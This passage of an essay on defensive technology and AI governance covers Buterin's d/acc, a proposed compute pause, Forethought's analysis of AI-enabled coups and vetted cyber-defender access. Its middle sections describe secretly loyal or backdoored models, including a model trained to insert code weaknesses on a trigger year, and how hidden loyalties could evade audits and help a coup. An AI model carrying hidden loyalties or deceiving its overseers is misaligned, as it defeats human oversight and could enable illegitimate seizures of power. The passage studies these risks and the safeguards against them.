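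Nobody has established where the virus came from, so the laboratory example is only a possibility. Decentralisation might not have helped anyway, since many independent laboratories could do the same research with less supervision. The World Health Organization's mistake is better evidence for Buterin's view. In March 2020 the organisation told the public that Covid was not airborne, but scientists elsewhere could keep collecting evidence that it was, since no authority could silence them. A fair judgement of the mandates would weigh the backlash against any deaths they prevented, which Buterin doesn't attempt.

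A central protector also needs people to trust it. In 2023 Buterin ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would rather let one body monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay it for everyone by ten years. A majority chose delay in all nine, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or a multinational body, and in seven by at least two to one. People who answer an Ethereum founder's polls are probably more suspicious of authority than most. But the magazine Big Think cites a 2025 Pew survey in which only 17 per cent of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, compared with 73 per cent in 1958.

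### A pandemic without orders

Buterin illustrates distributed defence with a story set in 2042, in which a new virus may have reached your city. Wastewater monitoring and open analysis of social media detected the last two potential pandemics early enough to stop them completely. This time, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, show a 60 per cent chance of at least 10,000 cases.

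Scientists identified the virus's genetic sequence yesterday, and a software update already lets pocket air testers detect it from a single breath or from 15 minutes in a room. Instructions for making a vaccine should be available within weeks, and any modern medical facility will have the equipment to follow them. Most people take no action yet, because filters and ventilation clean the air indoors. You have an immune condition, so your AI assistant, which runs on your own device, recommends only the safest restaurants. It relies on readings from thousands of other people's testers, and privacy-preserving cryptography reduces the risk of misuse.

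Two months later the pandemic is over. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when their tester beeped and stayed at home if they were infected. Together with the filters, this brought the average number of people each case infected below one.

In the story, devices do much of what governments did by order during Covid. The tester shows people when a mask is useful, so nobody has to impose a general rule. Filters reduce transmission without closing restaurants. A town that can make its own vaccine doesn't have to wait for a national programme. The shared readings show where the air is dangerous without giving a health ministry a record of everyone's movements.

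A simple calculation shows how much this scenario depends on the filters. If 60 per cent of people stopped spreading the virus entirely, each case would infect 40 per cent as many people as before. For the outbreak to shrink, filtration alone would have to bring the average number of people infected by each case below 2.5. The table gives the share of transmission that filters would have to remove for viruses that spread at different rates. The original strain of Covid was close to the first row, and measles is close to the last.

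| People infected by each case without precautions | If the 60% stop all their transmission | If they stop 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 36% |
| 6 | 58% | 68% |
| 15 | 83% | 87% |

Voluntary precautions could be enough to contain a virus like the original Covid, with fairly good air filters. Containing a virus as contagious as measles would require exceptionally clean air almost everywhere, including in homes.

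Institutions also have some work to do in the story. A laboratory has to sequence the virus, someone has to check that the vaccine is safe, and many landlords might install filters only if building rules required them. These institutions would have some authority, but they wouldn't need to know where anyone had been.

Distributed defence also needs funding, because openly published designs are hard to sell and a filter in a railway station benefits people who didn't buy it. Balvi, an organisation that began with an accidental windfall of cryptocurrency in 2021, funds air filtering, vaccines and cheap tests on condition that the results are open source. For larger sums, Buterin proposes "deep funding", in which jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models then estimate the remaining answers, and the models that best match the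 jurors' judgements have the most influence on who gets the money. This could spread funding decisions among many people, but somebody would still have to provide the money.

### Mountains, islands and castles

Buterin supports his claim that easy defence favours free government with a few historical cases. Switzerland gives its cantons a great deal of power and decides major questions by referendum. He attributes its survival partly to good political strategy and partly to its mountains, which make it hard to invade. Mountains also protected the stateless peoples of Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia, whom the anthropologist James C. Scott described in *The Art of Not Being Governed*. By contrast, Buterin calls the open Eurasian steppes "the exact opposite of a governance utopia". Drawing on the historian Sarah Paine, he also cites island states, where the sea makes trade easy and invasion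 difficult.

Counterexamples are easy to find. Albania is mountainous, and its communist rulers built well over 100,000 concrete bunkers, yet it was one of the harshest dictatorships in Europe. Japan is an island country, yet a military government ruled it from the early seventeenth century until 1868, after earlier rulers had confiscated the peasants' weapons. In both countries, barriers against foreign armies did not protect people from their own government.

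Buterin concedes a case of this kind when he says he wants defence like that of Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". A stone castle let a lord resist a king, but it also protected him from peasant revolts, and no peasant could afford to build one. Easy defence therefore spread power among the lords but left most people with very little of it.

### Cheap weapons and expensive ones

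Judging by the castle, the cost of a defence matters as much as its strength. George Orwell made a similar argument about weapons in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945). He thought ages in which the dominant weapon was expensive or hard to make tended to be despotic, while cheap and simple weapons gave ordinary people a chance, as long as nothing could counter them. In his view, tanks, battleships and bombers favoured tyranny, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades favoured democracy.

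The American historian Carroll Quigley made a related distinction in *Tragedy and Hope* (1966). "Amateur" weapons are cheap and easy to use, so a majority can force a minority to give way. "Specialist" weapons require money and long training, so the few who have them can rule the rest. The medieval knight was a specialist, but by the nineteenth century ordinary citizens could buy guns nearly as good as a soldier's. Quigley developed the argument in *Weapons Systems and Political Stability*, published after his death.

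Orwell's essay also contains a warning for d/acc that strong defence could coexist with very little freedom. He feared that the atomic bomb would divide the world among two or three vast states, none of which could conquer another. Each would be safe from invasion, and its rulers might be safe from their own people as well.

In *War and the Birth of the Nation State* (1973), the economic historian Richard Bean argued that changes in warfare after about 1400, including artillery that could break down castle walls, favoured larger and more centralised states. This fits Buterin's expectation that the strongest will rule when attack is easy. It is less clear that this made ordinary people worse off, since they exchanged a nearby lord for a distant king, and some of the new states later became democracies.

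Engineers then designed low, thick fortifications that could withstand cannon, but small states that could not afford them did not regain their independence. The republic of Siena began building a ring of these fortifications in the 1550s, ran short of money for both walls and soldiers, and surrendered in 1555.

The cases make more sense when ease of defence and cost are kept apart.

| | Ordinary people could afford the means | Only a few could afford them |
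|---|---|---|
| Defence was easier | Swiss valleys, where farmers fought with pikes and halberds: self-government | Castles: rule by local lords |
| Attack was easier | The steppes, where herders had their own horses and bows: raids, then conquest by whoever united the riders | Siege artillery: rule by kings who could pay for it |

Here, self-government goes only with defence that is both easy and affordable. Easy defence alone helps whoever already controls the walls, and cheap weapons alone can lead to conquest or, in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, to the destruction of cities. If either matters more for freedom inside a country, it is affordability, because a ruler can also benefit from easy defence. The link between self-government and the combination supports the design of d/acc better than Buterin's argument from geography does, because it explains why he needs both of his aims.

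This pattern, however, comes from a handful of chosen cases. Wealth, trade and religion also shaped these societies, and nobody could predict a country's constitution from its terrain or its weapons. The protection can also disappear. Scott ended his history of Zomia around the middle of the twentieth century, when roads, aircraft and telephones let governments reach the hills. Buterin fears that AI could do something similar everywhere, by giving rulers the capacity to watch people they once had to leave alone.

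On this reading, free software that anyone can use to find and fix flaws resembles the Swiss pike. A defence that needs a data centre costing billions is more like the castle, even if its owner never attacks anyone.

The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, doubts that "defensive" is a coherent category. "Defensive of who, from what?" he asked Big Think, which adds that almost anyone can present surveillance, censorship or monopoly as defence. Buterin had already accepted that some technologies would be hard to classify, and had compared "defence" to "freedom", a word that is useful even though people dispute its limits. That answers the complaint about borderline cases, but Weyl's question also applies to clear ones, because a castle is plainly defensive and still oppressive. To answer it, a supporter of d/acc has to name the people a technology protects and say whether they can use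 it against those who govern them.

Big Think also points out that responsibility becomes unclear in a distributed system. It may be nobody's job to repair something that breaks, and nobody may have the authority to step in when a local problem spreads.

### If AI arrives too fast

All of these defences take time to build, and people who work on AI safety object that there may not be enough of it. Buterin found this objection the most compelling. If strong AI is fifty years away, society has time to fill its buildings with air filters and secure its software. But if AI matches people in about three years and becomes superintelligent three years later, accelerating good technology is not enough, and someone also has to slow the dangerous kind.

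Spreading AI among many owners doesn't solve this problem, and Buterin himself is sceptical of it. Supporters of "polytheistic AI" hope that many companies with many AI systems will keep one another in check. Ethereum, a blockchain platform, has tried to maintain a similar balance among the programs that run its network. The share of the most popular program, Prysm, fell from over 70 per cent to under 45 per cent, but only because people deliberately worked to reduce it. If AI systems could improve themselves, the leading one might move ahead too quickly for anyone to restore the balance.

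In his 2023 essay, Buterin therefore proposed integrating people and machines more closely, starting with AI tools that a person steers at every step and leading to brain–computer interfaces. The essay offered no specific way to slow the dangerous forms of AI, but in 2025 he proposed legal liability and a way to temporarily shut down most of the world's large-scale computing.

### Liability

Liability means that someone who causes harm can be sued for it. Buterin prefers it to detailed rules because it doesn't depend on guesses about how AI will develop. SB-1047, a proposed Californian law, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million.

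He would begin with the users of AI, who decide what it does. They would want systems that follow their intentions closely, so companies would have a reason to build tools that extend human abilities rather than agents that act independently. Companies would also have less reason to keep their models closed, check their customers' identities or exclude whole regions.

But many users could not pay for a catastrophe. Suppose someone with assets of $1 million runs a system that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the user's expected loss is only $10,000. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company has more to lose than this user, and would still demand safe products. But he accepts that companies that develop AI or offer it as a service may have to share the liability.

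He also suggests making the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI system takes over their machines and uses them to cause a catastrophe. That would give hospitals, factories and laboratories a strong reason to improve their security. But it would also punish the victims of an attack, and many organisations already struggle with basic security. Such a rule would probably need to excuse owners who had taken reasonable care.

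Liability requires courts, so it depends on the state. But courts act after harm has occurred, and nobody needs their permission to build or use a system. Acting after the harm also limits what courts can do about the worst disasters, since no payment would compensate for a pandemic that killed billions. Militaries, which Buterin thinks are the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligent AI, are also largely above the law.

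### A pause for every large computer

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. They would do so only at a critical moment, for example if the actions of nearly superintelligent systems began to risk catastrophe. He thinks a year of "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

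One way to do this would be to register AI hardware and verify its location. Buterin also describes a more automatic method:

1. Manufacturers put a tamper-resistant chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
2. Each week the chip needs digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
3. The same signatures work for every machine, so the three bodies cannot keep one machine running without authorising all of them.
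4. If any of the three refuses to sign, all the machines stop.

The shared signature is meant to prevent favouritism. A government that orders a shutdown by law can exempt its own army or a favoured company. Under the shared scheme, an exemption would require different hardware, which random inspections might find. Buterin, who would rather limit everyone equally, contrasts this with a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should win a decisive lead in AI and then force China to accept limits.

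The size of the cut in hardware matters a great deal. Suppose research reduces the computing power needed for a given task to a third of its previous level each year. After two years the task needs one ninth as much. A tenth of the hardware could then do about 90 per cent of what all of it could do before, but a hundredth could do only about 9 per cent. Research would probably slow down during the pause, so this example may understate the time gained. Buterin calls both of his proposals stopgaps, and thinks that what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

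The pause does bring back a central authority, because three bodies could stop everyone else from using the most powerful computers. This is centralised defence, whatever technology enforces it, but it is much narrower than Bostrom's version. The three bodies could only let all the large machines run or stop them all. They would not watch anyone, choose whom to punish or decide what people may do with their own laptops.

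Even so, each of the three bodies would have a veto. One could refuse to sign until the rest of the world met some unrelated demand, and data-centre owners would lose billions in the meantime. The machines could also shut down by accident. If each body had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing to sign in any given week, the chance of at least one unwanted shutdown a year would be about 14 per cent. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce that to less than 0.02 per cent, but a single body that saw a real danger could then no longer stop the machines.

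A shutdown would also affect defenders. Companies that used large AI models to find software flaws or design vaccines would lose them, possibly when they were most needed, while an attacker with a smaller model could continue on consumer hardware. d/acc offers some protection because defences already in place, such as air filters and repaired programs, would keep working without a weekly signature.

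Somebody would also have to choose the three bodies, inspect the chip factories and replace a signatory that had fallen under one government's control, and Buterin does not explain who. But he shows that an authority can have the power to stop something without the power to watch everyone. How much this helps depends on whether dangerous AI continues to need large, visible quantities of hardware.

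### Buterin's position in 2026

Buterin was "very uneasy" about slowing technology in 2023, and in 2025 he wanted a pause only as a last resort. He has since become more willing to slow AI down. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he rejected "undifferentiated acceleration" and called for choosing a positive direction.

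The following month, Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, a leading e/acc advocate also known as Beff Jezos, on a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). They discussed whether anyone can steer technological progress and whether slowing AI is realistic or desirable. By November, Buterin supported slowing the race to build AI data centres, according to *Crypto Bubble Check* (Francis, 2026).

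Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, does not want even a trusted company to win the AI race. He opposes a plan that the writer Scott Alexander wants to keep open, in which AI companies that take safety seriously would build the most powerful systems first, pause to make them safe, and release them just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin asks whether the world would be better if everyone behaved the same way, and he thinks the plan fails this test because any group can believe that it is the good one. If several companies followed the plan, each might treat the others' progress as a threat, according to the account of his argument in EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). Buterin describes his confidence in all of this as "medium".

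EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that Buterin would distribute defensive AI tools so that no organisation has a decisive advantage. He has also suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would keep parts of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in different countries so that no single organisation could easily control the whole model. The article adds that he favours public access to models because it could reduce the advantage of closed companies and give more people defensive tools.

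The sandbox and public access suit different systems. A company can't publish a model's weights and also keep them divided among several countries, so someone would have to decide which models are too dangerous to release.

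## The case that concentrated power is the greater danger

A protector strong enough to stop every attacker may also be strong enough to ignore everyone else. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the Oxford research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. Their scenarios require AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. In April 2025 they thought existing systems fell far short of that.

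Most of their scenarios involve armies, but the argument applies to any defence that governments have good reasons to automate.

### Why rulers need other people

People who seize power in a coup still need soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. Stead and Hobbs fear that AI could remove this need. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that took power in a coup. So many people were unhappy with how the country was run that the soldiers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government.

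Taking power can require few people. Ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup, according to *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's article for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Davidson explains such cases using the work of the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so each tries to join whichever side the others will join. Plotters seize a radio station, announce that the army supports them, and hope nobody contradicts them. A tenth of an army can defeat the rest if the rest never find out that they all oppose the coup.

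Suppose a government builds a system that can see and shut down any machine on the country's networks. It stops foreign intruders from crippling hospitals and power stations, and at first thousands of people run it. Analysts decide which alerts are serious, engineers write the commands, and lawyers check that they are legal. If the head of government wanted to disconnect an opposition party the night before an election, many of these people would see the order. If the operation needed 1,000 of them, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody did would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent.

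Some years later the government replaces all but five of the staff with AI, which works faster, costs less and misses fewer intrusions. The five remaining officials all work in the same office, and the chance that none of them exposes the order is now about 95 per cent. The office has no new legal powers, and the country is better defended than before.

Real people do not decide independently, so the first figure is too optimistic. Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and many engineers and managers must have known. Brutal regimes have also found plenty of helpers, including the Khmer Rouge, which killed about a quarter of Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Rulers' dependence on other people has never guaranteed decent government, but it makes some orders risky for them to give, and automation can remove that risk.

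### Loyal AI, secretly loyal AI and exclusive access

One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader. A leader can want this without planning a coup, because obedient systems are useful. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can plausibly argue that military AI should follow their orders. Today's military systems follow instructions, and their human operators judge what is legal. If AI replaces those operators but is still designed to follow instructions in the same way, nobody is left to make that judgement.

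Emergencies make this more likely. In one of the report's scenarios, a country facing a powerful rival hurries to buy robot soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. The same could happen to our network-defence system. During a wave of foreign attacks, the government might order it to obey one office immediately and put off deciding the exceptions.

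Another risk factor is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. Davidson and his colleagues worry most about the heads of AI companies. A company's head could replace its engineers with obedient AI and tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Each generation could then do the same to the next, so a model the company sold to the army would already be secretly loyal before the army's inspectors tested it.

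A crude version of secret loyalty existed by 2025. Davidson told 80,000 Hours about an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the stated year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it was 2024. He thought testers could probably detect such tricks at the time, but expected more capable systems to hide them better. A secretly loyal network-defence system could repair every flaw in the country's networks except the few that whoever secretly controlled it wanted to exploit.

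The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to capabilities that help people seize power. Only a few companies can afford to train the best models, and they have sound reasons to keep dangerous abilities from the public, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. But a chief executive or a president may be able to demand an unrestricted version. Davidson imagines a company able to run hundreds of millions of copies of an expert-level system. An executive who secretly diverted 1 per cent of the company's computing power would have the equivalent of at least a million very capable people plotting full time.

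Exclusive access also makes the other two problems harder to detect. If the office that runs our network-defence system has much better AI than anyone else, it can find ways into parliament's and the army's computers that their staff do not know about. Outside inspectors would have to examine the system with weaker tools or rely on the supplier's own AI to judge whether the system could be trusted.

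### How a defence can make misrule last

A system that can disconnect a server spreading a virus can also disconnect one that a union is using to organise a general strike. A system that protects the state from attack also protects its government from rebellion, unless someone designs it to tell the two apart.

The fall of the Khmer Rouge shows that even protection against foreign invasion can do terrible harm. Cambodians did not manage to overthrow their rulers, and the killing ended because Vietnam invaded. A perfect defence against invasion would have kept the regime in power.

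Hadshar gives several reasons why AI could make such a regime unusually durable. Workers could not pressure the government by striking if machines did their jobs, and an uprising would have little chance against an army of machines. AI systems could also go on enforcing a dictator's values indefinitely after the dictator died. A government that dominated the world would have no foreign enemies to fear. She mentions that completely secure rulers might have less reason to torture or censor their opponents, but she does not find this very convincing, and their subjects would still depend entirely on their goodwill.

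Governments funded by taxes also need people to work and pay, whereas governments funded by oil can often neglect them. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar estimated that oil provides roughly 30 per cent of revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. She fears that AI could do to many countries what oil has done to Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, in which case other democracies could survive too. But the reason may instead be that Norway depends less on oil, and Hadshar expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually.

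Hadshar doesn't expect a country such as the United States to abolish elections. In her scenario, parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems, and the candidates compete to offer the most generous state payments. Most people are well off and fairly content, but a small group decides foreign policy and investment, and influences what everyone else reads. She gives more weight than Davidson to wealth and to people's ability to understand what is happening, and less to sudden seizures of power.

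These routes can reinforce one another, because people who have one kind of power can often use it to gain another. The sociologist Michael Mann divided the sources of power into ideological, economic, military and political ones, and our network-defence office already has a little of each. It can block a newspaper's website, cut off a company that displeases it, disrupt the army's communications and search politicians' computers for embarrassing secrets.

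The danger is greatest where rulers already face few checks. Davidson considers China and Russia more vulnerable than the United States because their leaders are already at least halfway through the process of concentrating power. Even the Chinese Communist Party still depends on workers to keep the economy running and on soldiers, who might refuse a truly terrible order. Obedient AI could replace both, and might let one person dominate the rest of the party.

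### How likely a seizure of power is

In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson said any figure for these risks would be made up. He thought a tiny group probably would not seize control of the United States, but he was not confident enough to put the chance below 1 per cent.

He later told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that only a few companies would build superintelligent AI, and that their chief executives would face few effective checks. He thought it less likely that someone would decide to do something outrageous, such as creating a secret loyalty, and that the plan would then work. He suggested about 40 per cent for each of these two steps, or 16 per cent for both, and treated this as roughly consistent with his 10 per cent. He then wondered whether his estimate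 should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the government. If each route independently had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of a coup by at least one of them would be 19 per cent.

These figures show where Davidson thinks a plot is most likely to fail, but none of them comes from data, and he gave no date by which the coup would have to happen. A more measurable sign is how soon armies adopt machines that can kill without a human decision. Hadshar's article cites forecasters on the website Metaculus, who gave a 30 per cent chance that at least one G20 country would field such a weapon by 2030.

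### Who might stop it

Davidson's main reason for optimism is that many people have some power today and would lose it in a coup. Legislators, generals, rival companies and the plotters' own employees all have an interest in preventing one. They will also have AI of their own. Judges and journalists, for example, could use it to work out how to save the courts from a president who had asked a model how to dismantle them.

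This protection depends on how far behind the others are. If AI research has sped up enormously and a company releases its models six or twelve months after it starts using them, the gap could be very large. The protection also depends on people acting on the advice they get. Davidson imagines politicians dismissing their AI's warnings about hidden loyalties as hypothetical. Hadshar told her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed and may not carry over to AI.

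Public resistance has a similar weakness. A network-defence system can't arrest anyone, so as long as human soldiers and police make the arrests, they can still refuse. But according to Singh, a coup succeeds when its opponents don't know how many of them there are. An office that could cut off telephones, broadcasters and army communications for a few hours might prevent them from finding out.

Foreign governments are unlikely to help reverse a coup. They often impose sanctions, but Davidson points out that they rarely restore democracy even in weak countries, and few would risk war with a nuclear power.

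Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, at least for companies. A hidden loyalty has to escape detection by every test that anyone invents later. Davidson describes an executive whose plot goes undetected for five years, until someone runs a new test on a stored copy of the model. Records of the training data could also reveal the plot. A plotter might also be unable to control enough of an army's AI systems, because the army would use hundreds of specialised ones on different machines. A head of government has less to hide, because openly demanding obedient systems can look like a legitimate exercise of authority.

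Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested that plotters might also fear their own AI, because a system that can conceal its loyalty to an executive could be concealing other goals from that executive too. Someone with a comfortable life might not accept even a 5 per cent chance of handing the world to a machine. Davidson agreed that this could discourage some people. But he expected deliberate secret loyalties to become possible before AI systems could deceive their makers on their own, since developers could train a model to pass particular tests.

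Slow government purchasing might give everyone else time to react, but governments can move quickly when they feel threatened. Hadshar gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb in only four or five years because its leaders feared that Germany would get there first. An army that avoids AI for years and then adopts it in a panic may have little experience of checking it. Governments could also adopt AI for network defence sooner than in the rest of the armed forces, because installing software takes much less time than building an army of robots.

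### Rules built into the system

Since many of these obstacles depend on people noticing in time, Forethought wants safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help a coup. Developers would train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to serve a party's interests or help anyone insert a secret loyalty. No individual would control enough military AI to stage a coup.

In our example, such rules could make the system refuse to disconnect parliament, the courts or a broadcaster, and require several officials in different institutions to approve any large shutdown. Waiting for approval would slow the response to an attack. In 2003 the Slammer worm infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes, so a shutdown that took three officials half an hour to approve would have come too late to stop it spreading.

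The system could act at once and ask for approval within an hour, but an hour's shutdown might be enough for a plotter. It would be safer to allow automatic shutdowns only for machines the country can do without for a while, and never for the institutions that could resist a coup. Attackers would then know which computers the system was slow to isolate, so those computers would need especially good protection of their own.

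Someone also has to interpret the rules. Suppose the law allows the office to disconnect terrorists, and the president declares strike leaders to be terrorists. An AI system that followed the intentions of the law's drafters would give them too much influence, particularly if they had kept those intentions secret. A system that always deferred to a court would let the judges stage a coup. A system that relied on its own reading might accept a loophole nobody had foreseen. Forethought has no complete solution, but recommends testing systems on a very large number of strange and controversial cases before anyone relies on them.

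Even AI that always obeyed the law could do harm. Filan pointed out that the United States exists because colonists broke British law, and Davidson conceded that lawful AI might prevent changes that later generations would welcome. The problem is worse in a dictatorship, where the ruler writes the law. Western companies could refuse to sell AI to such governments, but Davidson expects this would only delay them until China sold them its own.

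A ban on dangerous requests would also block legitimate network defence, because defenders have to find flaws before they can repair them. Forethought suggests allowing such work, recording it and having several people review the records with the help of AI. The records would list the country's weaknesses, so they would need strong protection from theft.

### Audits for hidden loyalties

Auditors look for goals that a model has learned to conceal. Ordinary testing may miss them, because a secretly loyal system would behave well until it received the right signal. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to examine the model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the code and records from its development.

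Companies would also take a digital fingerprint of each model as soon as they had trained it, and store copies in several safe places. If the fingerprint later changed, people would know someone had tampered with the model. An unchanged fingerprint could not show that the original model was trustworthy, so the audit has to come first.

For a network-defence system, this means no new version runs until the auditors have finished. If each audit took two weeks, the country would rely during that time on an older version that might not recognise the latest attacks. More people would also know how the system worked, and one of them might be a foreign spy. Emergency updates could skip the audit, but a plotter could then declare an emergency to avoid it.

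### Several suppliers

Davidson proposes that two companies' AI systems check each other. One might control a military robot while the other could switch it off. In our example, one company's AI would propose a shutdown and another's would have to agree.

Suppose each system independently has a 5 per cent chance of being secretly loyal to someone. The chance that both are is only 0.25 per cent, and even then they might be loyal to different people. But if each wrongly rejects 1 per cent of legitimate commands, together they will block about 2 per cent. The government also has to pay for two systems, and the weaker one may fail to understand an attack that the stronger one recognises.

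Independence is hard to achieve because two contractors might use the same company's AI to write their software, and both systems could then inherit the same hidden loyalty. Forethought therefore wants different contractors to use AI from different developers. This could also protect against intruders, who might not be able to use a flaw in one system against the other.

It is also an argument against putting all advanced AI development into one national project. Such a project could reduce racing between companies and make it harder for foreign spies to steal models, but it would leave outsiders without comparable AI to check it. Davidson told AXRP that a carefully designed central project might still be safer than the present arrangement, which puts few constraints on companies, though he would prefer several well-regulated projects. Hadshar warns that stronger government oversight could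 make it harder for a company to stage a coup but also make it easier for officials to do so.

A determined leader could try to remove all these safeguards. The three researchers reply that some are hard for a leader to remove alone, such as contract terms that need a supplier's consent, and that many people seize power only when an easy opportunity appears. This is plausible for an executive who drifts towards a coup, but less reassuring about a president who has already taken control of the courts.

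### Sharing access without arming attackers

The obvious way to prevent exclusive access is to give more people the same capabilities, but some of those people may be attackers. Here the fear of concentrated power conflicts most directly with Bostrom's fear that mass destruction could become easy. Hadshar accepts that concentrating power could make such destruction and war between great powers less likely, but she thinks the struggle to become the sole power could make other dangers worse.

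Forethought avoids a single answer by treating each capability separately.

| Capability | Who should have it | What this is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Designing weapons | A limited group that several government bodies oversee | Both a private army and the spread of weapons |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | People who secure critical systems first, then others | Attacks on systems that nobody has repaired yet |
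| AI research | A company's employees and its auditors | Secret loyalties too sophisticated for others to detect |
| Political and strategic advice | The public where possible, otherwise people from all parties and several institutions | One side outwitting everyone else |

Strategic advice is the easiest to share, because a terrorist gains little from knowing how to win an election. Knowledge of software flaws is much harder to share. The office in our example would have to give parliament's experts and independent auditors access to the same AI it uses, so that they could check its work and secure their own computers. Each additional group with access makes abuse by the office harder, but also gives thieves another place to steal from. Wider access would have to wait until defenders had repaired the most important systems, and meanwhile the public would have to trust a fairly small number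 of people.

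## The case for giving trusted defenders the strongest AI first

Davidson and his colleagues would give the people who secure critical systems first access to AI that finds software flaws. The leading AI companies began doing this on a large scale in 2026. The approach suits capabilities that help attackers as much as defenders and will probably spread eventually, whatever anyone does. Early access gives vetted defenders time to repair what they can before attackers get the same capabilities.

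### A head start

Giving trusted defenders the strongest AI first is a middle position between keeping a capability secret and releasing it to everyone. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes a programme meant to equip many kinds of defender and to give greater access to those the company has more reason to trust.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, distinguishes three degrees of differential access. A developer can promote access to a low-risk tool, manage access to a riskier one, or deny the riskiest to nearly everyone by default. Even with the riskiest tools, the institute would give defenders priority, so that they can prepare for attackers who obtain similar ones.

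Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". The first model that can do something new is usually expensive, but cheaper ones follow, so she doubts anyone can stop the spread permanently. She would use the delay to make society harder to hurt.

OpenAI's "defender's window" applies the same idea to computer security. In its October 2026 blueprint, OpenAI asks governments to require AI developers, companies that host models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also wants to tackle decades-old problems such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from CSIS, another American think tank, urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months.

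A head start protects a system only if someone finds the flaw, the software's maintainers repair it, and users install the repair before attackers get a comparable model. Suppose these steps take one, two and four weeks. If attackers get such a model after 14 weeks, users are safe with seven weeks to spare. But if the maintainers are so busy that the flaw waits 13 weeks for their attention, the process takes 20 weeks, and attackers have six weeks to exploit it. Finding flaws faster doesn't shorten that wait and may lengthen it.

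### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview. It is the largest trial of this idea so far with public results. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

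The partners maintain software that many other organisations depend on. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

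By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. One partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

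Firefox is a good example of how differential access should work. Mozilla needed privileged access to Anthropic's model to find the browser's flaws, but anyone can install the repaired version without applying to Anthropic or paying for the model.

On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The enlarged programme covered only a tiny fraction of them.

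### The repair backlog

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. These were the results for high- and critical-severity flaws by 22 May.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
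| Known to be repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had asked to receive some of the 530 reports before anyone checked them. About nine in ten of the flaws that people checked were real, so the main obstacle was the human work of confirming, explaining and repairing each flaw rather than false alarms. Some maintainers, already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated reports, asked Anthropic to slow down.

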